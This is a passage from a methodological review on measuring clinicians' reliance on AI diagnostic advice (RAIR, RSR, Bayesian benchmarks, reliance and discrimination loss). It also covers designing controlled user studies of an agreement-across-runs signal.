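Researchers can avoid the second problem by asking about each answer separately, but then people may not distinguish between the questions. Ventura and colleagues showed each of 418 members of the British public 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, and asked after every prediction how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The participants had trouble telling these three things apart. Doctors might do better, since they know more about what an accurate prediction looks like.

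The same study found no steady improvement in calibration over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising because the participants never learned which predictions were right. A doctor who never finds out what happened to the breathless woman after she left the emergency department is in much the same position.

Strong and colleagues reviewed 57 studies, 28 of which reported that trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI went up. They warn against reading such increases as evidence that clinicians rely on the AI appropriately. In Nigeria, for example, clinicians reported high trust in an AI system but were weak at filtering out its bad advice. Questionnaires can still help explain why clinicians ignore a good system, which we can't learn from their behaviour alone.

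### Counting what clinicians do with advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the usual behavioural measures side by side. The simplest is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = (final decisions that match the AI) / (all decisions)

If the doctor's final answer is pneumonia and so is the AI's, the case raises the agreement rate. But the doctor may have thought of pneumonia before looking at the screen, in which case the AI changed nothing. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to record the clinician's answer twice, before and after the advice. They can then calculate the switch fraction:

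switch fraction = (switches to the AI's answer) / (cases where the first answer differed from the AI's)

For answers that are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a doctor first puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, the AI puts it at 80% and the doctor moves to 50%, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. If the doctor is choosing between two diagnoses, the weight can only be 1 (the doctor switched) or 0 (the doctor didn't). The weight is undefined when the doctor and the AI agreed from the start.

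The switch fraction and the weight of advice do not show whether a change was for the better or for the worse. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two further measures. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept the right answer, out of all cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

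| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Good switch, raises RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance, lowers RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Good refusal, raises RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance, lowers RSR |

Both measures leave out cases where the clinician and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. If a patient has a blood clot in her lung, but the doctor's first diagnosis is heart failure and the AI's is pneumonia, neither measure counts the case. Yet a doctor who ordered a scan because of the disagreement would have used the advice very well.

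Some researchers define over-reliance more loosely, to include any final answer that matches wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that this mixes up people the AI misled with people who had already made the same mistake. They reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten reported RAIR, eight the switch fraction and eight the agreement rate, so their results often cannot be compared. Twenty of the 22 collected answers before and after the advice, but 20 also tested lay people or online crowd workers, so most experience with these measures comes from people with no professional stake in the answer.

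Asking doctors to record a first answer can also change how they behave. A doctor who has just typed "heart failure" may feel committed to it, or may have thought harder than usual because the form required an answer. In a real emergency department, the AI's suggestion might be on the screen before the doctor has formed a view. Results from a before-and-after study therefore apply most directly to software that shows its answer only after the doctor has given one.

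### Two clinicians who switch equally often

Suppose two clinicians, Dr Ames and Dr Bell, each work through a set of cases and disagree with the AI on 60 of them. The AI is right in 40 of these disagreements and the clinician is right in 20. Each clinician switches to the AI's answer 29 times.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 29/60 = 0.48 | 29/60 = 0.48 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
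| Switches from right to wrong | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| RSR | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Right final answers | 39 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

Dr Ames is fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, while Dr Bell follows wrong advice more readily than right advice. A hospital that looked only at how often they switched would conclude that they used the AI in the same way. Someone who switched in 29 cases picked at random would score about 0.48 on RAIR and 0.52 on RSR and would get about 30 answers right, which is better than Dr Bell did.

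Random switching generally gives RAIR and RSR values that add up to 1, so a sum above 1 is a sign of some real judgment. Dr Ames's sum is 1.35 and Dr Bell's is 0.75.

But good judgment about individual cases doesn't guarantee more right answers overall. A clinician who always followed the AI would show no judgment, scoring 1.00 on RAIR and 0.00 on RSR, but would get 40 answers right, one more than Dr Ames. This is because the AI is right in two-thirds of their disagreements, and Dr Ames follows it in fewer than half. To tell whether a gain in RAIR is worth a loss in RSR, a reader needs to know how many cases each is based on.

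The scores are also imprecise. Dr Ames's RSR of 0.75 is based on 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.89. Collecting even 60 disagreements per clinician requires a large study, because clinicians and AI systems agree on most cases.

### Measuring whether clinicians use the signal

RAIR and RSR measure reliance on advice in general. To test whether clinicians use a consistency signal, researchers also have to compare how often clinicians follow high-agreement and low-agreement advice, though the obvious way to do this can be misleading.

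Take the 1,000 answers again, 800 of them right, and give the same cases to a doctor who is right 75% of the time. There are only two possible diagnoses, and the doctor's errors are independent of the software's. The doctor and the software will then disagree on 350 cases:

| | AI right, doctor wrong | AI wrong, doctor right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 180 | 75 | 255 |
| Low agreement | 20 | 75 | 95 |
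| All disagreements | 200 | 150 | 350 |

Now suppose the doctor never looks at the agreement label but can often recognise good advice from the case itself, and so follows 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. This doctor will follow 141 of the 255 recommendations with high agreement (55%) and 29 of the 95 with low agreement (31%). This difference of 25 percentage points arises only because advice with high agreement is more often right, but it looks like a strong response to the label.

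The remedy is to calculate the difference separately for right and wrong advice:

D(right) = following rate for right advice with high agreement − following rate for right advice with low agreement

D(wrong) = following rate for wrong advice with high agreement − following rate for wrong advice with low agreement

Both differences are zero for the doctor who never looks at the label. If a doctor looks only at the label, and follows 80% of high-agreement advice and 30% of low-agreement advice, both differences are 50 percentage points.

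A large D(right) is mostly welcome, though part of it may come from right answers that the doctor rejected because of a needless warning. D(wrong) is harder to interpret, because it could be large either because low agreement put the doctor on guard, as the designers hope, or because high agreement made wrong advice more persuasive. Only a comparison with clinicians who saw the same advice without a label can distinguish these two explanations. In the table, right advice with low agreement makes up only 20 of the 350 disagreements, so a study that draws its cases at random will measure D(right) very imprecisely.

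### The best use a doctor could make of it

Doctors use an AI's advice poorly if they follow it blindly or ignore it. Researchers can compare their decisions with the Bayesian benchmark, which is the decision a doctor would make by using Bayes' rule to give every piece of information its correct weight.

Suppose the doctor is 75% sure that the breathless woman has heart failure, and the only alternative is pneumonia. The software says pneumonia, with high agreement. In the invented example, the software gives a right answer with high agreement in 72% of cases and a wrong answer with high agreement in 10%. So the odds that it is pneumonia are

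(0.25 × 0.72) : (0.75 × 0.10) = 0.18 : 0.075

which is a probability of 71%. If the software says pneumonia with low agreement, the odds are (0.25 × 0.08) : (0.75 × 0.10), or 21%. The table of disagreements gives the same figures, since 180 of 255 is 71% and 20 of 95 is 21%.

A doctor who is 75% sure should therefore follow contrary advice labelled high agreement and reject contrary advice labelled low agreement. Over the 1,000 cases, this rule gives 855 right answers, compared with 750 for the doctor alone and 800 for the software alone. The software is right in 57% of all disagreements, so a doctor who couldn't see the label would do best to follow it every time, which gives the same 800 right answers as the software alone. The 55 extra right answers all come from low-agreement cases, where the label gives the doctor a reason not to switch.

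When agreement is high, a doctor who disagrees with the advice should switch diagnoses only if they are less than 88% sure of their own. When agreement is low, no doctor in this example should switch. A doctor who was 75% sure of heart failure should become slightly surer, at 79%, because with only two possible diagnoses, advice that is right 44% of the time is weak evidence against the diagnosis it gives. A researcher who used the weight of advice would see the doctor move away from the advice and might attribute this to stubbornness.

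Real doctors may not make these calculations well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with professional radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

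The example assumes this independence, but a radiologist and an AI who look at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. Under independence, the doctor and the software are both wrong on 50 of the 1,000 cases, so when they agree they are right 92% of the time. If they were both wrong on 100 cases, with their individual accuracies unchanged, they would be right only 87% of the time when they agreed. To set a benchmark for its own doctors, a hospital has to measure how often the doctors and the software are wrong on the same cases.

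### When a sensible decision turns out wrong

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives 1 as the ideal value for both RAIR and RSR. The doctor in the example scores below 1 on both, even though this doctor follows the Bayesian rule and nobody with the same information could do better. The doctor switches in 180 of the 200 cases where the AI is right, for a RAIR of 0.90, but also in 75 of the 150 cases where it is wrong, for an RSR of 0.50. By the usual definitions, the doctor over-relied on the AI 75 times and under-relied on it 20 times.

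*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls reliance "outcome-graded" if researchers judge it by whether the advice turned out to be right, and "strategy-graded" if they judge it by whether following the advice gave the better chance of being right. A doctor who accepts advice that has a 71% chance of being right will be wrong 29% of the time without having judged badly.

Outcome-based grading is fair when people can check the answer immediately. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path, so there is little excuse for accepting a wrong one. Fok and Weld list 29 experiments in which an AI explained its advice. The explanations let people check the answer in only five, and those were the only five in which explanations clearly helped the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The list includes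 a study on treating sepsis, where the explanations did not allow such a check.

A line such as "9 of 10 runs agreed" can improve a doctor's decisions, although it doesn't let the doctor check anything either. Fok and Weld's argument would imply that the line is of little use, but *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) counters that information can improve decisions merely by being correlated with the truth. In the invented example, the label raises the number of right answers from 800 to 855 without verifying any of them.

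The objection also matters more for some uses of RAIR and RSR than for others. Researchers can tell little from an RSR of 0.50 alone about whether a doctor behaved sensibly. But if they randomly assign doctors to two displays and give them the same cases, both groups face the same unlucky cases, so a difference in RSR is still informative. If one display raises both RAIR and RSR, it is better for those cases. The objection applies again when one score rises and the other falls, as would happen with a label that made all advice more persuasive.

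*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring the strategy by comparing people's results with four quantities. To illustrate these with the 1,000 cases, suppose Dr Cole follows half of all contrary advice, regardless of the label or anything else that would indicate whether the advice is right.

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of the doctor alone and the AI alone, here 800 right answers.
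- The benchmark, R, is the result of the best possible use of the information, here 855.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best result possible for someone who follows contrary advice as often as Dr Cole does. That person would spend all 175 switches on advice with high agreement and get about 822 answers right.
- The actual result, B, is 775 for Dr Cole.

The difference R − R₀, or 55 answers, is the most that combining the doctor and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

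reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 33/55 = 0.60

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 47/55 = 0.86

Dr Cole loses 33 answers by following the AI too rarely and 47 by following it in the wrong cases, which is the discrimination loss. Showing Dr Cole the software's overall accuracy might correct the first loss. Correcting the second requires something that separates good advice from bad, such as a consistency signal that Dr Cole actually uses. Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues define appropriate reliance by how often a rational person follows the AI, which leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. That criticism is fair if we look only at the following rate, but the discrimination loss includes failures to reject wrong advice.

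Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments with lay people, and in one of them it changed the explanation of the results. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people more sceptical in general would have addressed the smaller problem.

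In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal user would barely have beaten the AI alone, so no display could have made the two together much better than the AI. Researchers could avoid this problem by calculating the baseline and the benchmark from a pilot study.

In the last of the three experiments, which is relevant to the before-and-after method, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others gave their own first. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without making people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

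This approach needs much more data than RAIR and RSR. Researchers must record each person's answer before showing the advice, and they must estimate how likely the person and the AI each are to be right for every kind of case. Guo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with 200 people who judge 20 cases each, or 4,000 decisions, and few studies of doctors collect nearly that many.

Even 4,000 decisions may be too few if every case is a different text. When no case repeats, the calculation assumes a rational person would have known the right answer to each one, so the benchmark comes out too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and they check the grouping on decisions they had set aside. For a consistency signal, a study could group cases by whether agreement was high or low and whether the doctor was unsure, fairly sure or very sure.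 A moderately large study could fill these six groups, but the benchmark would leave out everything else a good doctor notices about a patient.

The method also assumes that the final decision is either the person's first answer or the AI's. This limits its use in medicine, where a doctor may respond to a disagreement by ordering an ultrasound instead. However, unlike RAIR and RSR, its scoring rule can weight errors differently. Researchers can count a missed heart failure as worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, which changes how sure a doctor should be before switching to the AI's answer.

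### What four studies of clinicians found

Campagner and colleagues took a more practical approach, applying a set of 14 measures to four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although their numbers for the individual studies add up to 314 clinicians, most of them from the endoscopy study.

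| | Endoscopy videos | Spine X-rays | ECGs | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all advice | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

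The table shows why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Radiologists' final decisions on the knee scans matched the AI 71% of the time, but the AI's advice led them to switch to its answer in only 3% of cases. For the X-rays, the agreement rate was almost the same, but such switches were about six times as common.

The two bias measures are odds ratios. Automation bias compares how often clinicians gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice with how often they kept it. A value below 1 means they usually kept it. Self-anchoring bias compares how often they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they switched, so a value above 1 means they usually kept the wrong answer. The radiologists who read the knee scans kept a wrong answer roughly seven times for every time they accepted the correction.

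Across all four studies, automation bias was 0.19 and self-anchoring bias was 2.00, which convert roughly to an RSR of a little over 0.8 and a RAIR of about a third. These clinicians were good at resisting wrong advice but poor at accepting right advice. A consistency signal might therefore help them more by making them take stable advice seriously than by warning them about unstable advice. This is the opposite of the invented example, where the ideal doctor gained only from the warnings.

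In the ECG study, when the AI gave advice without an explanation, novices switched their answers after 25% of recommendations and experts after 6%. The novices' self-anchoring bias was 0.51, so they accepted right advice more often than not. Their automation bias was 0.62, but the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.48, so it is unclear whether they gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they kept them. The same signal could plausibly help experts by encouraging them to switch and novices by discouraging them from switching.

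Campagner and colleagues also calculate a single score for appropriate reliance, which is the share of all cases in which the clinician responded well to the advice. Some cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start are included. If both were right, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident. If both were wrong and the clinician stayed wrong, it counts only if the clinician became less confident. The score was 0.51 overall and 0.28 for the knee scans. Another measure, appropriate influence, compares this score with the one expected by chance if the clinician and the AI decided independently. It was slightly negative overall (−0.05) and strongly negative for the knee scans (−0.59). The knee-scan result implies that the radiologists would have scored about 0.55 by chance.

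That result is less bad than it sounds, because a radiologist who is already certain and right can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case counts as a failure. Experts therefore score lower the more often they are sure and right without help.

The score also depends heavily on details of the calculation. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) applied the same formula to largely the same data and got a pooled score of 0.28 instead of 0.51. It reports 0.17 for the ECG study, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. One likely reason is that the ECG study doesn't seem to have recorded confidence, so the two papers may have counted cases of initial agreement differently. A hospital that required a minimum score before buying a system could accept or reject the same product depending on which calculation it used.

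The simpler counts are more consistent. Cabitza and colleagues found that clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements. The AI contradicted the clinician's first answer in only about 27% of cases, so this fits the 7% switching rate that Campagner and colleagues report for all advice. In both papers, self-anchoring was strongest among the radiologists who read the knee scans. Even with so little switching, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1).

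The differences between the four studies are much less certain. In the X-ray study, seven orthopaedists and 12 images gave 84 decisions, so an agreement rate of 75% would normally have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Campagner and colleagues report confidence intervals only one or two points wide for its subgroups, which can't be right if they are meant to cover other orthopaedists and images. For the knee scans, they report automation bias of 0.02 overall but at least 0.03 in every subgroup. They also say that they chose the four studies mainly to illustrate the measures and did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

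## How to design a user study that isolates the effect of a signal

Measures such as RAIR and RSR describe what clinicians did with advice, but not whether a signal caused it. To test that, researchers have to give similar clinicians the same cases and the same advice, and change only the signal. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who saw a rating and a traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. But the physicians who saw them also read a note about ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a light of any colour might make physicians recheck the recommendation next to it. The trial can't show whether the gain came from the information in the light, the note or the extra checking.

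Suppose a hospital wants to know whether physicians make better diagnoses when "9 of 10 runs agreed" appears under the AI's answer. It can recruit 72 physicians for an hour each, which is enough time for about six written cases per physician.

### Adding a signal that carries no information

Comparing physicians who see the signal with physicians who see the same advice without it isn't enough to show why the signal helps. If the first group does better, the signal may have shown them which advice to doubt, or it may just have made them stop and think. They may also have done better because they expected to. Such expectations can be hard to change. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people who worked with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster even after the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

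Drug researchers handle this problem with a placebo. According to *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a proper control produces the same placebo response as the real treatment. A screen with no signal can't do that, so the study needs a third group that sees an uninformative signal. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle the real labels among the cases. The line on the screen looks the same and shows high agreement just as often, but it has no connection with whether the advice is right. Physicians in this group must get the same explanation of the signal as those who see the real one. This deceives them, so the researchers need ethical approval and should tell the physicians afterwards.

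The invented set of 1,000 cases shows what the third group adds. Suppose a doctor who sees no label follows 60% of the advice that contradicts their own diagnosis and gets 780 cases right. With the real label, the doctor follows 80% of contrary advice with high agreement and 30% with low agreement, and gets about 818 right. With shuffled labels, a doctor with the same habits follows 71% of all contrary advice and gets about 786 right. So about 6 of the 38 extra right answers came from following the software more often, and 32 from the information in the label.

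Shuffling also gives the same advice about the same patient a high-agreement label for some physicians and a low-agreement label for others. If the two groups follow the advice at different rates, the label caused the difference. This effect is harder to isolate with the real signal, because high and low agreement occur on different cases.

However, a shuffled label can do harm. A physician who would have spotted a wrong diagnosis may accept it because of a random "10 of 10", and the comparison with the real signal then exaggerates the value of the information. A fourth group could see a neutral line instead, such as "Please check this answer against the findings". In a similar test of explanations, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) gave online participants working on social security decisions no explanation, a "placebic" one or one they could act on.

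A hospital deciding whether to buy the feature mostly cares about how the real signal compares with no signal, but comparing it with the uninformative signal and the neutral line shows whether a cheaper reminder would work as well.

### Including cases on which the signal misleads

Each physician's six cases could be divided like this:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 2 | 1 (false reassurance) |
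| Low agreement | 1 (needless warning) | 2 |

If researchers left out the two misleading cases, a physician who followed the label without reading anything else would get every answer right (with only two possible diagnoses), and the study could not detect harm.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a set of 12 questions spread evenly over these four types. An even split is good for measuring each type, but it makes the "real" signal uninformative within the study, because advice is right half the time whether agreement is high or low. With the 2-1-1-2 split, advice is right two-thirds of the time when agreement is high and one-third of the time when it is low. Researchers should still report each type separately, then weight the results by how often the types occur in practice (72%, 10%, 8% and 10% in the invented example). The weighting doesn't correct for physicians becoming more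 suspicious because half the advice they see is wrong.

Every display now appears with both right and wrong advice, which makes this a factorial design. Its main advantage is that it can show an interaction, where the effect of the display depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose physicians without a signal follow 60% of both right and wrong advice. If the signal raises the rate for right advice to 75% and lowers the rate for wrong advice to 45%, the interaction is 15 − (−15), or 30 percentage points. If it raises both rates to 75%, the interaction is zero, and the signal has only made physicians follow more advice, right or wrong.

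Crossing the signal's level with correctness matters for the same reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. The two effects could not have been compared if certain advice had always been right.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a factorial design in which 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed the same eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Human experts produced all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Because the advice was otherwise the same, a difference between the two groups could be attributed to the label. Each physician got accurate advice on six cases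 and inaccurate advice on two. The researchers randomised which two, so each X-ray appeared with accurate advice for some physicians and inaccurate advice for others, and the difficulty of particular cases couldn't be mistaken for an effect of bad advice.

Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but the label made no clear difference to how often they were right. Gaube and colleagues also found no significant interaction between the label and the accuracy of the advice, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Their figures for radiologists imply an odds ratio of 0.75 for the interaction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 1.46, so the label could have mattered much more for one kind of advice than for the other. In a simple design with four equal groups, measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many participants.

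### Showing the advice at once or after a first answer

RAIR and RSR require a first answer from physicians before they see the AI's advice. Giving that answer commits them to a diagnosis, and it also means they look at the case twice, which might improve their diagnosis even without AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided and then diagnosed them again the same day with a language model, so some of any improvement could come from the second look. The second look matters less in a study of signals, because the physicians in every group answer twice.

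Showing the advice from the start takes less time and is closer to how many products work, but the advice may steer what the physician looks for. Researchers can still compare the groups' accuracy without recording each physician's answer before the advice, because physicians are randomly assigned to a display.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, an adjusted difference of 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The design doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, because the clinicians who answered first automatically got a written comparison of the two opinions, while for the others it was optional.

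Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the software along with the case. The software was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not appear to do so in the transcripts. Advice that shifts towards the physician's own view would confound a study of signals, because agreement across runs might then partly reflect what the physician had typed. It is safer to generate all the advice and labels beforehand and show every physician the same stored text.

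Asking for a first answer also prevents researchers from fixing the number of disagreements in advance. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that this number depends on what the participants answer. If the 72 physicians agree with the AI on four of their six cases, the study yields only 144 disagreements, or 48 per display. A pilot can identify cases on which physicians and the AI often differ.

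The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, lists timing among the factors that may affect clinical performance. A hospital that knows when its product will show advice should use that timing in the study. If it doesn't know, it can randomise the timing within each group, though this splits the sample again.

### Using the same physicians or different ones

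Agarwal and colleagues faced the same choices in their experiment with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Radiologists are expensive, and comparing separate groups would have required a large number of them, so each radiologist worked under several conditions. The team used three versions of the experiment, each with a different weakness.

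| Version | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | What could still bias the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients in each condition | 159 | Read 15 patients under each of the four conditions, in random order | Practice, and habits carried over from an earlier condition |
| Same patients in every condition | 33 | Read 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart | Memory of an AI prediction from an earlier session |
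| Without AI, then with it | 35 | Read 50 patients twice | The benefit of a second look |

The main result was similar in all three, which is more convincing than a result from any one alone. The clinical history brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the reference diagnosis, while the AI predictions made no clear difference on average. Radiologists moved towards a prediction shown on the screen but not towards one from an earlier session, so the two-week gap seems to have been long enough. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that radiology studies often leave at least a month. Radiologists also got faster with practice, so a study that measures time has to balance the order of conditions.

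When cases are scarce, each physician can work under every condition without seeing any case twice. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), each of 15 readers worked on nine of 45 cases, three without help and three with each of two AI systems. Three different readers covered each case, one under each condition, so no condition had an easier set of cases.

Physicians would carry what they learn from a consistency signal into the next condition, even with a gap between sessions. A physician who has learned to look for "9 of 10 runs agreed" may read something into its absence, and one who sees both real and shuffled labels may decide that neither is worth much. It is therefore better to give each physician one display throughout and vary only the type of case, much as Gaube and colleagues did with their labels. This makes the comparison less precise, because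 the groups will differ by chance in how good their physicians are.

### Choosing cases and deciding what counts as right

The wrong advice should preferably be mistakes the software really makes. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* used an easier method, showing the opposite of the correct recommendation on 6 of 24 trials. That gives the researchers full control, but an invented mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a real one, and it has no real agreement across runs. Real mistakes take more work to find. If the software is right on 95% of cases and half of its errors are stable across runs, only one case in 40 gives false reassurance, so researchers would need to run the software on about 320 cases to find eight.

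The cases should also be new to the model. Everett and colleagues used unpublished vignettes based on real patients. A published case may be in a model's training data, and the model could give the same answer ten times because it has memorised the case. That consistency would not be evidence of how the model handles new patients.

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that an experiment of this kind needs an identifiable truth to score decisions against. For the breathless woman, that could be a diagnosis made after the ultrasound and several days of treatment. Often no definitive test exists. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists how likely each condition was, and counted a condition as present if their average estimate exceeded 50%. They then repeated the analysis with other definitions and got similar results. In a study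 of signals, the experts must not see the AI's answer, because their estimates may shift towards it and make the software look better than it is.

When physicians answer in free text, a marker who knows which group an answer came from may favor one group. Everett and colleagues hid both the group and whether a clinician or the AI had written the answer. The two markers' scores correlated at 0.91, but the markers also reconciled scores that differed by more than two points out of 19. If the 0.91 includes reconciled scores, it overstates how well they agreed independently. Researchers testing a signal should delete phrases such as "nine of ten runs agreed" from the answers before marking, because they reveal the group.

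### Preparing physicians without changing the result

Physicians know that no patient will suffer if they answer a vignette carelessly. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus, which they were more likely to win if their probability estimates had a smaller squared error. This rule rewards radiologists for reporting what they believe. One who believes that a condition is 70% likely can expect a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. The bonus did not significantly change the effects, which is mildly reassuring for studies that can't afford one.

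The same team trained participants with written instructions, a video and 50 example patients, and let them start only after they answered comprehension questions correctly. This prevents a signal from failing merely because participants didn't know what it was. But a hospital that introduces the software with a one-page email will have less prepared users and may see different results.

To test the second premise, researchers should ask physicians how many of 100 answers with a given label they expect to be right. This question should come after the last case, because asking it earlier would draw attention to the label. Feedback on individual cases should also wait until then, or physicians in the shuffled group will find out that their labels mean nothing.

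The order in which clinicians see correct and incorrect advice can build or destroy their trust. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists only correct suggestions on the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility. This imitates a product with a good record, but it probably makes people more likely to accept the first error. Random order is more neutral, and it stops physicians from using the order to predict where the errors are.

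Excluding physicians who misunderstood or ignored the instructions can undo the randomisation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six participants did not follow the procedure, all in the group that answered first. With everyone included, that group took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not statistically significant. Without those six participants' cases, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Comprehension checks should therefore come before randomisation, and the main analysis should include everyone who was randomised.

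Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, matters because the design allows many comparisons, and some could appear significant by chance. Three displays give three pairwise comparisons, and repeating these for each of four case types gives twelve. If the signal had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. The plan should name the main comparison, the exclusions and the statistical model.

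### Physicians and cases are both samples

The 72 physicians will make 432 assessments, but six assessments by one physician tell us less than six by different physicians, because a good physician tends to be right on all of them. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per physician, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the correlation between two assessments by the same physician. If ρ is 0.2, an assumption that a pilot would have to check, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2, or 2. The 432 assessments are then equivalent to about 216 independent ones, or 72 for each display.

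If about 60% of final diagnoses are right, the difference between two displays will have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the study would probably miss a gain the size of that in Qazi and colleagues' trial. They also had 72 physicians, but divided them into two groups instead of three and used a graded score, which holds more information than marking each diagnosis right or wrong.

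Adding physicians helps more than adding cases per physician. If the 72 physicians each assessed 12 cases, their 864 assessments would be equivalent to 270 independent ones. If 144 physicians each assessed six cases, the same number of assessments would be equivalent to 432 independent ones. However many cases one physician reads, their assessments are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between assessments by the same physician. That limit is five here.

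The formula applies to comparisons between groups of physicians. If each of the 72 physicians instead read two cases under each display, differences in skill would largely cancel out, and the margin of error would fall from 16 points to about 10. Researchers who compare separate groups accept the larger margin to avoid carry-over.

The cases are also a sample, which the design effect above does not account for. A signal may help a lot with one patient and do harm with another. Suppose its effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With only six cases in the study, this variation alone gives the average effect a margin of error of about 12 points, even with a thousand physicians. With 24 cases, the margin is 6 points. Each physician can read just a subset of the cases. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026),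 each of 32 readers assessed a random 25 of 195 patients.

Radiology researchers have dealt with this for decades through multi-reader, multi-case studies. Typically 4 to 10 radiologists read images from 25 to 100 patients with a disease and a similar number without it, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. The analysis allows for variation among readers and among cases, so that, as Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, explains, the results generalise to other readers and other cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out the most common model:

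θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

In a study of displays, θᵢⱼ would be the accuracy of reader j with display i, usually measured as an AUROC. The overall average is μ, τᵢ is the effect of the display, Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how far this reader's response to the display differs from the average response. The errors εᵢⱼ are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, and a misleading image can cause all of them to make a mistake.

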